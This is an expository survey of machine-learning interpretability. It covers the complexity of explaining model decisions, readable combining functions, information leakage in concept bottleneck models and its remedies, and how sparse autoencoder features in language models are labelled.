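A function is monotone if increasing a variable can move the output in only one direction or leave it unchanged. For example, a bank might insist that a default never helps an applicant and that long residence never hurts. Biau (2026), in *Influence as soft sparsity*, mentions credit scoring and medical risk factors as cases where experts expect monotonicity. Biau also explains that assuming it still leaves so many possible functions because the number of monotone yes/no functions of K variables, known as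 the Dedekind number, grows very fast. Its logarithm is only about √K times smaller than the logarithm of the number of all yes/no functions.

Monotonicity still helps a reader more than the count suggests. It determines the decision in row 8 of the loan table, where the applicant has a steady income, no default and long residence. The applicant in row 5 is approved and differs only in lacking long residence, so a monotone combiner must approve row 8 too. Monotonicity also prevents a variable's effects from cancelling out on average, as they do in parity. Biau shows that, for a monotone function with all combinations equally likely, the average effect of flipping a variable equals the difference between the average outputs with and without it. That difference is therefore zero only if the variable never matters.

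Monotone functions can be hard to learn from examples. Biau bounds the sum of these average effects over all variables and derives an error guarantee that shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the sample size. Halving the guaranteed error would require raising the sample size to its fourth power, for example from a thousand cases to a trillion. He also proves that in the worst case no method can make the error shrink faster than an inverse power of that logarithm.

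Sparsity, the assumption that few variables matter, rules out the most possible functions. If only three of the 112 bird attributes affected the answer, there would be 227,920 possible trios and 256 possible functions for each. A person who knew the right trio would have to read only the eight rows of its truth table.

### What it takes to explain one decision

Somebody who follows a combiner should be able to answer questions about its decisions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, turned this into a way of comparing models. They stated several questions exactly and worked out how much computation each one takes for different kinds of model with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output:

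1. Minimum change required: given a model, a case x and a number k, is there a case that differs from x in at most k variables and gets a different output?
2. Minimum sufficient reason: given a model, a case x and a number k, are there at most k values in x such that every case sharing them gets the same output as x?
3. Check sufficient reason: given a model, a case x and some of its values, does every case sharing those values get the same output as x?
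4. Count completions: given a model and fixed values for some of the variables, how many ways of filling in the others lead to the output 1?

A single change, acquiring a default, would turn combiner B's refusal in row 8 into an approval. The smallest sufficient reason for the refusal is two values, no default and long residence, because B refuses everyone who has both, whatever their income. Both answers correctly explain the decision, and either would alarm the bank.

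| Question | Decision trees | Linear models with a cut-off | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method of finding one stays fast as models grow. For a coNP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a counterexample. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete question involves one search inside another. To find a small sufficient reason in a neural network, for example, a computer has to search through sets of input values and, for each set, search for an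 input that has those values but gets a different output. The #P-complete questions require counting solutions, which most theorists believe is harder still.

Linear models do well on the first three questions because a computer can rank the variables. In row 5, combiner A gives the applicant 2 points for steady income and spares her the 1-point penalty for a default. These are her two most helpful values, and together they guarantee at least 2 points, enough for approval, while income alone does not. For any linear model, a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason by trying the most helpful values first. Trees have no such ranking, and the smallest reason may draw on questions from many branches. But a computer can count completions in a tree by working upwards from the leaves, which it can't do with a weighted sum. Barceló and colleagues therefore could not rank trees and linear models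 against each other, but both do better than neural networks on most of the questions and worse on none.

They do not claim that computational difficulty is the right definition of interpretability, which most writers define in relation to people. Under standard assumptions, their results rule out a fast general procedure for answering all four questions from any network's weights. But the results concern the worst case in a whole class of models, and a particular network may be easier. With ten yes/no concepts, a computer can answer all four questions from the full table of inputs and outputs, whatever the network. Even a network with 112 inputs may be easy to explain if somebody knows what it computes. If it computes parity, for example, flipping any one input changes the output, and the only sufficient reason for an output is the full list of input values.

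A model can also be easy to explain case by case and hard to explain in general. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, asked whether there are at most k variables whose values settle the output in every case. For linear models this question is coNP-complete, but the same question about a single case can be answered in polynomial time. Suppose a card awards 2, 4 and 6 points for three facts and 1 point for a fourth, and approves at 4 or more. The fourth fact never affects the decision, because it would matter only if the other three added up to exactly 3, and their total is always even. For a long card with large weights, checking whether a fact matters becomes the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast general solution. A person can therefore see every weight in a linear model and still be unsure which variables ever affect its decisions.

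Bassan and colleagues found the reverse for trees and neural networks, where the general question is easier than the question about a single case. This is because a function has only one minimal set of variables that settles every output, while a single decision can have exponentially many minimal sets that settle it.

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that when an additive model has curves in place of weights and its variables are yes/no, minimum change and minimum sufficient reason can be computed in polynomial time. This holds even if each curve is a neural network, since a computer can evaluate the curve at both values. Continuous variables reduce this advantage, because minimum change is then NP-complete for neural curves, as it is for ordinary networks. This matters for concept bottleneck models, whose encoders often pass on a probability such as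 0.81 rather than a "yes". Rounding the concepts to a few fixed values would make the explanations tractable, and the paper recommends this kind of transformation.

Explanations can become hard to compute again when variables interact. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied additive models whose terms may each depend on several variables. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for unrestricted networks, even when the number of variables per term is capped at some fixed number. Such a cap is therefore not enough to keep explanations tractable. Explanations are easier to compute if the variables fall into small separate groups and interact only within their own group, because a program can then analyse each group separately and combine the results.

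On a data set of home-equity credit applications, Refaeli and colleagues used such a grouped model and looked for reasons for its decisions that would hold under small changes to the other variables. The smallest reasons contained 21% of the variables on average. A standard procedure, which starts with all the variables and removes each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient, left 55%. The shorter reasons are just as valid, so most of the variables in the standard procedure's reasons were unnecessary. Keeping interactions simple reduced accuracy somewhat. On bicycle rentals, accuracy was 0.916 with pairwise terms and 0.930 with four-way terms, but the four-way models were much harder for the program to analyse.

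### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for combining functions that people can read comes from a medical project of the 1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a program that learned if-then rules from the same records produced a rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The doctors could explain why. Hospitals sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment made them more likely to survive than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients that treatment. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others that nobody had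 found.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using an additive model with some pairwise terms. The asthma pattern was visible in the model as a term that lowered the predicted risk, and an expert could correct or delete that term.

Everyone on the project knew what "asthma" meant, and the records presumably stated correctly who had it. The danger was in the sign of asthma's effect, which is part of the combining function. The effect was also real in the data, so testing accuracy on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger.

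Anyone could have examined the neural network by entering a patient twice, with and without asthma, and comparing the two predictions. For a suspected problem, this may be all that a hospital needs. But the tester must think of asthma first or else test every variable, and changing one variable at a time reveals little about how variables act in combination. With a readable combining function, people can see effects they did not suspect. They can also delete the line that produces an effect, whereas a network may have spread the same effect over thousands of weights.

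A main term can be misread if the model also has pairwise terms. For example, a model's main term could add 1 to the risk for asthma while its asthma–age table subtracts 3 for asthma in every age group. A doctor who looked only at the main term would conclude that the model treats asthma as a danger, although the net effect of asthma is −2 at every age. *Purifying Interaction Effects* shows that additive models with interactions generally have this problem, because different sets of tables can represent the same function while seeming to contradict each other. The paper's remedy is to move everything that main effects can explain out of the pairwise tables and into the main terms, as in the functional ANOVA. In the example, the main term for asthma would become −2 and the table would contain only zeros.

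### Combiners built to be read

Additive models with pairwise terms are the smallest step beyond a points card. A user can look at a curve for each variable and a coloured grid for each pair. Combiner B needs only one pair. A card makes exactly B's decisions if it gives one point for steady income, gives another if the answers on default and residence match, and approves applicants with two points. With 112 variables there are 6,216 possible pairs, so a designer has to select a few. Even with every pair included, a card with a cut-off and only single and pairwise lines cannot reproduce some functions, such as parity on three variables.

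Rules offer more freedom. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and others, 2023) presents the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a new rule for each case. Neural networks select the relevant concepts and set whether each should be present or absent. The system then applies the rule to the concept values. For one applicant the rule might be "approve if there is a steady income and no recent default". She can read it and check that it leads to the decision she received.

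However, the next applicant may get a different rule. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* describes a similar design for a self-driving car, in which a network processes the scene and produces both the concepts and the weights of a small linear model. If it gives "ambulance" a weight of 2, an engineer can see why the car braked this time, but she can't tell what weight an ambulance will have at the next junction. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge in *Foundations of Interpretable Models* that parameters which depend on the input make a model's behaviour unpredictable on unseen data. In the terms of premise 4, such a system provides an account of each decision but no general account of how decisions vary.

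Barbiero and colleagues propose solving this with a memory, following Debot, Barbiero and others in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024). Training produces a fixed list of rules, and a neural network selects one of them for each case. People can read the whole list before anyone uses the system. Barbiero and colleagues compare this to a thermostat with 365 knobs, where only one knob works on any given day and a light shows which one.

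This either solves the problem or only moves it to the selector, depending on what a person wants to know. If every rule in the memory rejects applicants without a steady income, the system will never approve such an applicant, whichever rule the selector picks. More generally, if every rule meets a condition on single decisions, so does the whole system. This is a gain over an opaque network, where nobody could establish such a condition by reading.

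Conditions that compare two applicants do not carry over. Suppose the memory contains just two rules:

1. Approve if there is a steady income and long residence.
2. Approve if there is a steady income and no long residence.

If the selector picks rule 1 for applicants with a default and rule 2 for everyone else, the system makes exactly the same decisions as combiner B. Yet neither rule mentions defaults, so a reader of the list would reasonably conclude that they don't matter. The applicant in row 8 gets a short, readable and accurate explanation, that she was refused because she has lived at one address for a long time, but it leaves out that the opposite rule would have applied if she had a default on her record.

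The selector works from the raw input, so it can also respond to information outside the readable variables. It might choose between the two rules by the applicant's postcode, for example, and then premise 3, that information reaches the output only through the readable variables, would also fail. If a memory held only the rules "always approve" and "always refuse", the selector would make every decision and the rules would not help explain any of them. Researchers could put an upper bound on the selector's influence by measuring how often the rules in a memory disagree about the same concept values, since the selector has no influence where they all agree.

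The thermostat has the same weakness. The light shows Donald Duck which knob works today, but he can't plan for tomorrow unless he knows the schedule. If the schedule were simple, say one knob for each day of the year in order, he could predict the room's temperature all year. Likewise, if the selector were a short decision tree over the readable variables, the tree and the rules would form one larger tree. Premise 4 would then hold for the whole combiner if a person could follow that larger tree.

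## Whether a named concept carries only what its name says

In a memory of rules, a selector that reads the raw input can let an applicant's postcode influence decisions even though no rule mentions it. An ordinary concept bottleneck model has no selector, and its designers intended the bottleneck to keep such information out. But training a model to name concepts correctly does not guarantee that each variable carries only its stated meaning (premise 2) or that the output depends on the input only through the variables (premise 3).

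### Corrections in the original experiments

Koh and colleagues compared their three ways of training the encoder and combiner with an ordinary network:

| Training | X-ray grading error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Only joint training lets errors in the final answer change how the encoder represents the concepts. On birds, the joint model was also the only one to come close to the ordinary network.

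They then simulated an expert who replaces the encoder's values with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its combiner had learned from true values. Accuracy on birds also rose substantially, but only after the expert corrected several groups of attributes. The bird results are optimistic, since the simulated expert never makes a mistake and the researchers had given every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote.

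The bottleneck also made models less dependent on image backgrounds. In one test, each bird species appeared against its own kind of background during training, and the researchers shuffled the backgrounds before testing. The ordinary network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck model misclassified 48.2%.

Replacing the x-ray model's small neural combiner with a linear one made corrections less effective, although accuracy before the corrections was similar. A likely reason is that the arthritis grade is not a weighted sum of the findings, so a linear combiner improves less when given perfect values. More worryingly, in a joint model that gave the concepts very little weight during training, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The combiner had evidently been using information in the predicted values other than the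 concepts.

### How a score can carry a second message

Encoders usually output a score between 0 and 1, and a combiner can learn to treat two scores differently even if a person would read both as "yes". Suppose a model's concept list includes bone spurs but omits narrowing of the joint, which also affects the grade. The encoder can still detect the narrowing from the pixels. If it scores knees with a spur at 0.83 when the joint is narrowed and 0.61 when it isn't, the spur score contains information about both features, and the combiner can use both.

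Joint training can reward hiding extra information in a concept's score. A common penalty for a concept that is present is −ln(score), which is 0.19 for a score of 0.83 and 0.49 for 0.61, so the lower score adds about 0.31. If the combiner would otherwise have to guess between two equally likely grades, its own penalty would be ln 2, or about 0.69, and the hidden signal could reduce that almost to zero. When both penalties count equally, the signal lowers their total.

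Giving the concepts five times as much weight raises the extra loss to 1.54, which is too much if half of the knees must get the lower score. But the encoder can use a smaller gap between scores. Scores of 0.99 and 0.97 differ in loss by only 0.02, or 0.10 at the higher weight, and a sufficiently flexible combiner can still distinguish them. Measuring how often the encoder names the concept correctly doesn't detect either gap, because all four scores count as a correct "yes".

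A simple combiner does not prevent leakage. In the loan example, no points card could reproduce combiner B from plain yes/no values. With graded scores, a card with a single line can do it:

| Applicants | Score for steady income | Card: approve at 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Rows 1 to 4 (no steady income) | 0.05 | refuse |
| Rows 5 and 7 | 0.95 | approve |
| Rows 6 and 8 | 0.55 | refuse |

Every score falls on the correct side of 0.5. Anyone can follow the card, and it makes exactly the same decisions as combiner B. But the interaction between default and residence has moved into the encoder, where nobody can see it. A designer who insists on a readable combiner (premise 4) may therefore get a model that no longer satisfies premise 2.

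This happens in trained models too. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) gave models a linear combiner and added nonlinear terms to the tasks, so that no weighted sum of the true concepts could solve them. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, and stronger training on the concepts generally did not offset the increase.

### Measuring leakage

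The clearest early evidence came from models with only one concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained a separate model on each of the ten x-ray concepts and compared it with predicting the grade from the concept's true value. A model that uses only the concept should do no better than the true value does, but the joint models did far better. For the tenth concept, the true value gave an error of 0.80 and the joint model an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts. The model's single concept value therefore held almost as much information for predicting the grade as all ten values together.

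The independent and sequential models stayed much closer to the true concept's performance, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that only independent training might achieve what the design was meant to. In the same year, Mahinpei and colleagues reported that sequential models also leak, and Parisini and colleagues describe this leakage as similar in degree to that of joint models. Sequential models can leak because an encoder trained without the final task still produces scores that reflect its uncertainty, and a combiner trained on those scores can use any pattern in them.

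Margeloiu and colleagues also used heat maps to find which pixels affected each concept. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. This evidence is weaker because, as they admit, the mapping methods may not suit these models. The labels may also partly explain the results. If all birds of a species are labelled with the same attributes, an encoder can predict them well by recognising the species, without using the pixels that show the leg.

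Parisini and colleagues turned the comparison with true concepts into two scores. Concept–task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept ĉᵢ gives about the answer y, beyond what the true concept cᵢ gives:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

As before, I is the mutual information. H(y) is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain it is before anything is known, and dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts give about each other:

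ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Subtracting the second term is necessary because real concepts are often related. For example, birds with black wings often have black tails, and an encoder that reflects this correlation is not leaking.

If all eight rows of the one-line loan card are equally common, the decision has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether an applicant truly has a steady income removes 0.31 bits, but the leaking score removes all 0.81, so its concept–task leakage is 0.50/0.81, or about 0.62. Its interconcept leakage is zero, because the score reveals whether the answers on default and residence match but gives no information about either answer alone, and the formula compares concepts only in pairs. An encoder could hide information from the concept–task score in the same way, by splitting it between two concepts so that neither number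 is informative without the other.

Even so, the leakage scores detect much that accuracy misses. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both models predicted every concept and every final answer correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's accuracy remained perfect, while the other's fell to 67 percentage points below that of a combiner trained on true values. The model that got worse had higher leakage scores.

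Across eight data settings, the correlation between concept–task leakage and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest value, which is modest, came from images of skin lesions, one of the two real data sets. An older measure, which trains extra networks to predict each concept from the others' representations, had a correlation of −0.06 on the same images. It also assigned substantial leakage to models that could not have any.

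In the same experiments, models also leaked more when training gave the concepts little weight, and when the combiner received logits, which are unbounded scores, instead of probabilities. Raising the weight on the concepts reduced leakage, but not to zero, and raising it further harmed training. Leaving out a significant fraction of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the biopsy concepts, so the model may learn to store that information in its score for the tumour's grade. A doctor who then corrects the grade would also change what the model has recorded about the spread.

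### Routes around the concepts

So far, the extra information has been inside the concept scores, which breaks premise 2. In some models it bypasses the scores and breaks premise 3 instead. The most direct route is a side channel from the input to the combiner. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can cleanly correct a single concept in such a model, because the side channel may also encode that concept. If a radiologist deletes a bone spur from the concept list, the side channel may still pass information about it to the combiner.

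In concept embedding models, the route by which extra information reaches the combiner is less visible. For each concept, the encoder computes two lists of numbers from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It also computes the probability that the concept is present, uses it to mix the two lists, and passes the mixture to the combiner. Training checks the probability against the concept's label but not what else the lists contain. In earlier experiments on the bird task, removing up to 90% of the concepts left these models' accuracy essentially unchanged, although it should have fallen if the combiner had relied on the named concepts.

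Parisini and colleagues computed their leakage scores on the probabilities in these models. The scores fell as training put more weight on the concepts, as they do in ordinary bottleneck models. But as that weight increased, the lists of numbers carried more information about other concepts, so someone who checked only the probabilities would have concluded that leakage was disappearing.

According to *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), an energy-based concept model uses the same encoding of the image to detect the concepts and, until somebody corrects a concept, to predict the answer. Until then, the displayed concepts are a second output rather than a step toward the answer. Even if their values had no leakage by either formula, that would not show how the model reached its answer.

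Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, looked for leaked information in the models' internal representations instead. In one experiment, models had to name the shape of an object in a picture. The concept list omitted the colours of the floor and wall, which were relevant to the task, and the orientation, which was not. The researchers then measured how much the representation reduced uncertainty about the omitted factors, beyond what the listed concepts already revealed:

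| Model | Floor and wall colour | Orientation | Accuracy on shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 20.6% | 100% |
| Concept embedding | 15.8% | 40.9% | 100% |
| Energy-based | 47.1% | 46.4% | 100% |
| Autoregressive, with yes/no concepts | 18.4% | 26.6% | 29.7% |
| Bottleneck with a strong leakage penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.1% |

The energy-based model retained about as much of the omitted information as a network with no concepts. The ordinary bottleneck model retained less, but it was right every time on a task where the listed concepts alone would allow only about 30% accuracy. Most of its success therefore came from information not covered by the concepts' names.

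A high leakage score can also mislead, as it does for the autoregressive model, which predicts concepts one after another and passes only yes/no values to its combiner. Its representation contained as much colour information as the ordinary bottleneck's, but its accuracy of 29.7% suggests that hardly any of that information reached the answer. To establish that a bottleneck blocks information beyond the named concepts, an examiner has to know which numbers the combiner receives and what information they contain.

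### Why a correct value can produce a worse answer

A correction replaces the encoder's score with a new number, which erases any extra information the old score contained. The one-line loan card refuses the applicant in row 8, whose steady-income score is 0.55. If a clerk confirms that she has a steady income and enters 1, the card approves her, although the fact on record has not changed. If the bank trained the model to reproduce B's decisions, this correction introduces an error.

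Skirzyński and colleagues found the same effect in trained models. They generated pictures of robots of two fictional types, which differ in the shape or presence of body parts, so they knew every concept and the exact rule connecting concepts to type. When the concept list matched the rule, replacing every uncertain concept with its true value raised a bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network. Corrections from a simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised it only to 86.0%. In another version, where an image-and-text model labelled the concepts automatically, correcting them lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than guessing.

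To find out why, they rounded each model's own concept scores to yes or no and fed them back in. This left the yes-or-no answer for every concept unchanged, but accuracy fell by about as much as it did when they replaced the scores with the true values. The corrections did harm mainly because they erased the extra information in the scores, not because the true values were misleading. The test is useful because it needs no expert or correct labels.

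A related problem is that "yes" has no obvious value on an unbounded scale of scores. For their bird models, Koh and colleagues entered "yes" as the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training and "no" as the 5th. When they gave the combiner probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but the error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

Corrections can also fail without any leakage if the encoder makes two mistakes that cancel out. Suppose an applicant has a steady income, no default and short residence, which is row 5, and combiner B should approve her. The encoder wrongly records a default and long residence, which is row 7, and B approves her anyway because the default and residence answers still match. A clerk notices the false default and removes it. The file now looks like row 8, and B refuses her. If the clerk corrects the residence too, B approves her again. A test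 that corrects every concept at once would not reveal the refusal.

Some failures come from gaps in the concept list. In another version of the robot task, the list named six specific foot shapes instead of the general distinction between pointed and flat feet, and 40% of the test robots had a foot shape not on the list. With every listed concept corrected, the bottleneck model was right on 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. Corrections could not supply the missing shapes because the model had no variable for them. The concept embedding model did encode the unfamiliar foot shapes, which Skirzyński and colleagues recovered with 99% accuracy by training a separate predictor on those robots. However, a predictor trained on familiar robots could not reliably recover them, so encoding the shapes did not ensure that the model could use them.

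### Ways to reduce leakage

The simplest remedy is to pass the combiner only yes/no values. If the encoder and combiner are also trained independently, training does not reward either for encoding extra information in those values. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero for such models.

How much accuracy a model loses when yes/no values replace concept scores depends on how complete the concept list is. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) compared the two. With 112 bird attributes, accuracy was 67.5% with scores and 67.3% with yes/no values. With 892 concepts on a set of photographs in 100 categories, it was 39.3% with scores and 38.0% with yes/no values. These losses are small compared with the fall from 100% to about 30% on the shape task, where the concepts left out most of what mattered.

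Restricting concepts to yes/no values is less strict when a model averages over many draws of them. Park's models draw many combinations of yes/no values according to the encoder's probabilities, apply the combiner to each and average the results. An applicant with a steady-income score of 0.55 would have a steady income in 55% of the draws, and one with 0.95 in 95% of them. The combiner can't treat 0.55 as a special code, but the difference between the two scores still affects the average. Park reports finding no leakage in tests, though an auditor might prefer a model that rounds each score once to yes or no.

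Almudévar and colleagues keep the scores but add a training term that penalises any information in them beyond the concept itself. The term pulls each yes/no concept's score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, whatever else is in the image. The model also adds random noise to every score, which obscures small differences such as that between 0.99 and 0.97. This is a version of the information bottleneck, a method of training a representation to keep only the information relevant to one quantity.

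On the bird task, a medium penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.4% compared with 77.6% for an ordinary bottleneck, while a strong penalty reduced it to 73.5%. Some information still leaked under the strong penalty, where the representation reduced uncertainty about the omitted attributes by 2.4%, compared with 3.8% in the ordinary model. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy should not count against the method because it came from information the concepts do not name. This is right if the aim is to know what the model relies on, but it will not persuade a hospital that wants the more accurate diagnosis.

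Another approach is to represent the relations between concepts explicitly, so that the encoder is less likely to encode them in the scores. Park's model does this with latent classes, which are typical combinations of concepts discovered during training. In Park's illustration, three quarters of people with earrings also wear a necklace, but only a quarter of those without earrings do. The link is a "dressed-up" appearance, and among dressed-up people, those with earrings are no more likely to wear a necklace than those without. If a user marks earrings as present, the model uses an exact calculation to raise the probability of the dressed-up class and therefore of a necklace.

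This makes each correction more effective and avoids some of the odd combinations that arise when a user fixes one concept and leaves related ones wrong. Five corrections raised accuracy on birds to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a model that passes on yes/no values but treats the concepts as unrelated. Rule-based combiners add structure later, in the step from concepts to answer. They do not stop leakage by themselves, because a rule applied to a leaking score also uses the leaked information.

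### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that useful models often need leakage, which most of this research treats as a defect. Experts can rarely list every concept that matters, and labelling each one for thousands of images is expensive. The input then contains information about the answer that the concepts lack (I(Y; X | C) is well above zero), and a strict bottleneck has to discard it. Since people are reluctant to use models that are much less accurate, he concludes that designers should let the missing information through and control where it goes.

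He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the leftover part R of the representation to hold all the information about the answer that the concepts miss:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The other is localisation, which requires everything a concept contributes to the answer to be in the part of the representation that changes when somebody corrects that concept. A correction then changes the concept and leaves the leftover information intact.

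To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors the model makes when all its concepts have their true values. He tested this on photographs of birds, using a model with only 22 concepts and 500 unnamed variables. It classified 73.3% of the photographs correctly, against 47.6% for a strict model trained independently. It recognised the concepts about as well as the strict model and improved when an expert corrected them.

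The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. Both had linear combiners, so he listed the five variables with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5. A model with unnamed variables but without the extra penalty shared 2.0 with the strict one. He asks why the more accurate model shouldn't count as interpretable if the strict one does.

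Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), with Espinosa Zarlenga among the co-authors, replied a few months later in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They proved that a model can meet the localisation condition exactly, and the sufficiency condition as closely as one likes, yet still give worse answers after a correction. A simple example, though not the construction in their proof, shows the danger of correcting one part of a representation that the combiner uses together with another. In this example, an unnamed variable records whether the right answer matches the encoder's prediction of a concept. The combiner can find the right answer by comparing the two, even if the prediction is wrong. But if a person then corrects the concept and leaves the unnamed variable unchanged, the comparison gives the wrong answer.

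The added penalty covers only the case where every concept is correct, but a busy expert will fix just a few. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and tested 512 random orders of correction. With the penalty, correcting every concept helped on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the model at some point did worse than with no corrections. A further penalty, for any single correction that increases the error, reduced this to 51.4%.

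Those percentages make the harm sound greater than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average error rises at all at any point. The largest rise along an order averaged only 0.0054 before the further penalty and 0.0004 after it. However, these are averages over many photographs, so a tiny rise can hide serious harm to a few cases. This reply weakens the defence of leakage but does not defeat it for people who want an accurate model that they can usually improve by correcting it.

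The argument is less convincing for auditing. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete concept list, even strict models cannot fully explain their predictions. This confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining the true answer. A strict model with 22 concepts cannot account for everything that makes a bird a particular species, but its output depends only on those 22 values. It makes more mistakes, but the concepts and the combiner fully explain each one. The leaky model was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the strict one was wrong, and its concepts do not explain how it got them right.

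Comparing weights does not close this gap. Five weights of 0.5 add up to 2.5, while 500 weights of 0.01 add up to 5. If the variables have similar values, the 500 small ones can together outweigh the five that appear in the explanation. A bank using such a model could truthfully name the concepts that individually mattered most in a refusal, even though unnamed information decided the outcome. Auditors often have to rule something out, such as a lender's use of applicants' postcodes, and they can't do that with a partial list of reasons. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may allow a model to rely on misleading patterns, with consequences for fairness and privacy, but sets the problem aside because it affects neural networks in general. Auditors still have to address it, since excluding such patterns is one of the main reasons to want a bottleneck.

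Still, if some leakage is unavoidable, its location matters to an auditor. Suppose the concepts are yes/no values and everything else travels through a separate, declared channel, as in Steerling-8B's combination of named concepts, unnamed concepts and residual. An auditor can then hold the concepts fixed, replace the channel's contents with those from another case and count how many decisions change. If the extra information is inside the concept scores, the auditor can round the scores and count the changed decisions. Either test can show how often unnamed information decides the outcome, but identifying that information requires a way to interpret variables that nobody named in advance.

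## Whether the meaning of a sparse autoencoder feature tells what it does

Sparse autoencoders are the best-known tool for finding variables that nobody named in advance. The features they find play the role of the concepts in a bottleneck model, and the layers after them are the combiner. In a language model, this combiner can have billions of weights, and nobody designed it for people to follow.

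### How a feature gets its label

Language models appear to represent far more concepts than their activation vectors have entries. This is possible if each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are present at once, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. Cunningham and colleagues used a single matrix both to detect features and to rebuild the activations, but later designs usually give each feature two vectors, rᵢ for detecting it and wᵢ for rebuilding:

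cᵢ = σ(rᵢ · a + bᵢ)

â = d + c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₘwₘ

a = â + e

Here a is the network's activation vector, cᵢ is how active feature i is, and σ is a function that sets most features to zero. Training fixes the constants bᵢ and d. â is the rebuilt activation, and e is the part of a that the features do not rebuild.

A language model labels the feature afterwards by describing the texts on which the feature is most active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) scored each label by giving it to a second language model with 100 texts, half of which activate the feature, and having the model guess which ones do. The score is the fraction of guesses that are correct, so random guessing would score 0.5.

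Some labels describe more than single words. Peng and colleagues list a feature from congressional speeches labeled "criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress", and another, labeled "Byzantine Empire", that is active on English, French and Spanish texts.

This kind of label summarises when cᵢ is above zero, which depends on rᵢ. The labelling model receives no information about wᵢ, the vector the feature adds to the activations, or about what later layers do with it.

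### When a feature is active and what it changes

Suppose the bank's loan model were an ordinary network, and an autoencoder found a feature active on exactly those applications with a recent default. The label "recent default" would get a perfect score, but you couldn't predict from it how switching the feature on would change the model's decisions. If the later layers computed combiner B, then for an applicant with a steady income, switching it on would turn a refusal into an approval if their residence was long, and an approval into a refusal if it was short.

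In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features' effects in the weights. A language model has an input vector for each token in its vocabulary and an output vector for scoring that token as the next one. Multiplying rᵢ by the input vectors estimates which tokens activate feature i. Multiplying wᵢ by the output vectors, after a normalisation step, estimates which next tokens the feature makes more likely.

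Liu and Deng then used three measures of whether a feature's highest-scoring tokens belong together:

1. Spelling similarity among the top ten tokens. For each pair, this is 1 minus the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. "http" and "https" are one edit apart, so they score 0.8.
2. Similarity between the vectors of the same ten tokens, as a measure of whether the model treats them as related.
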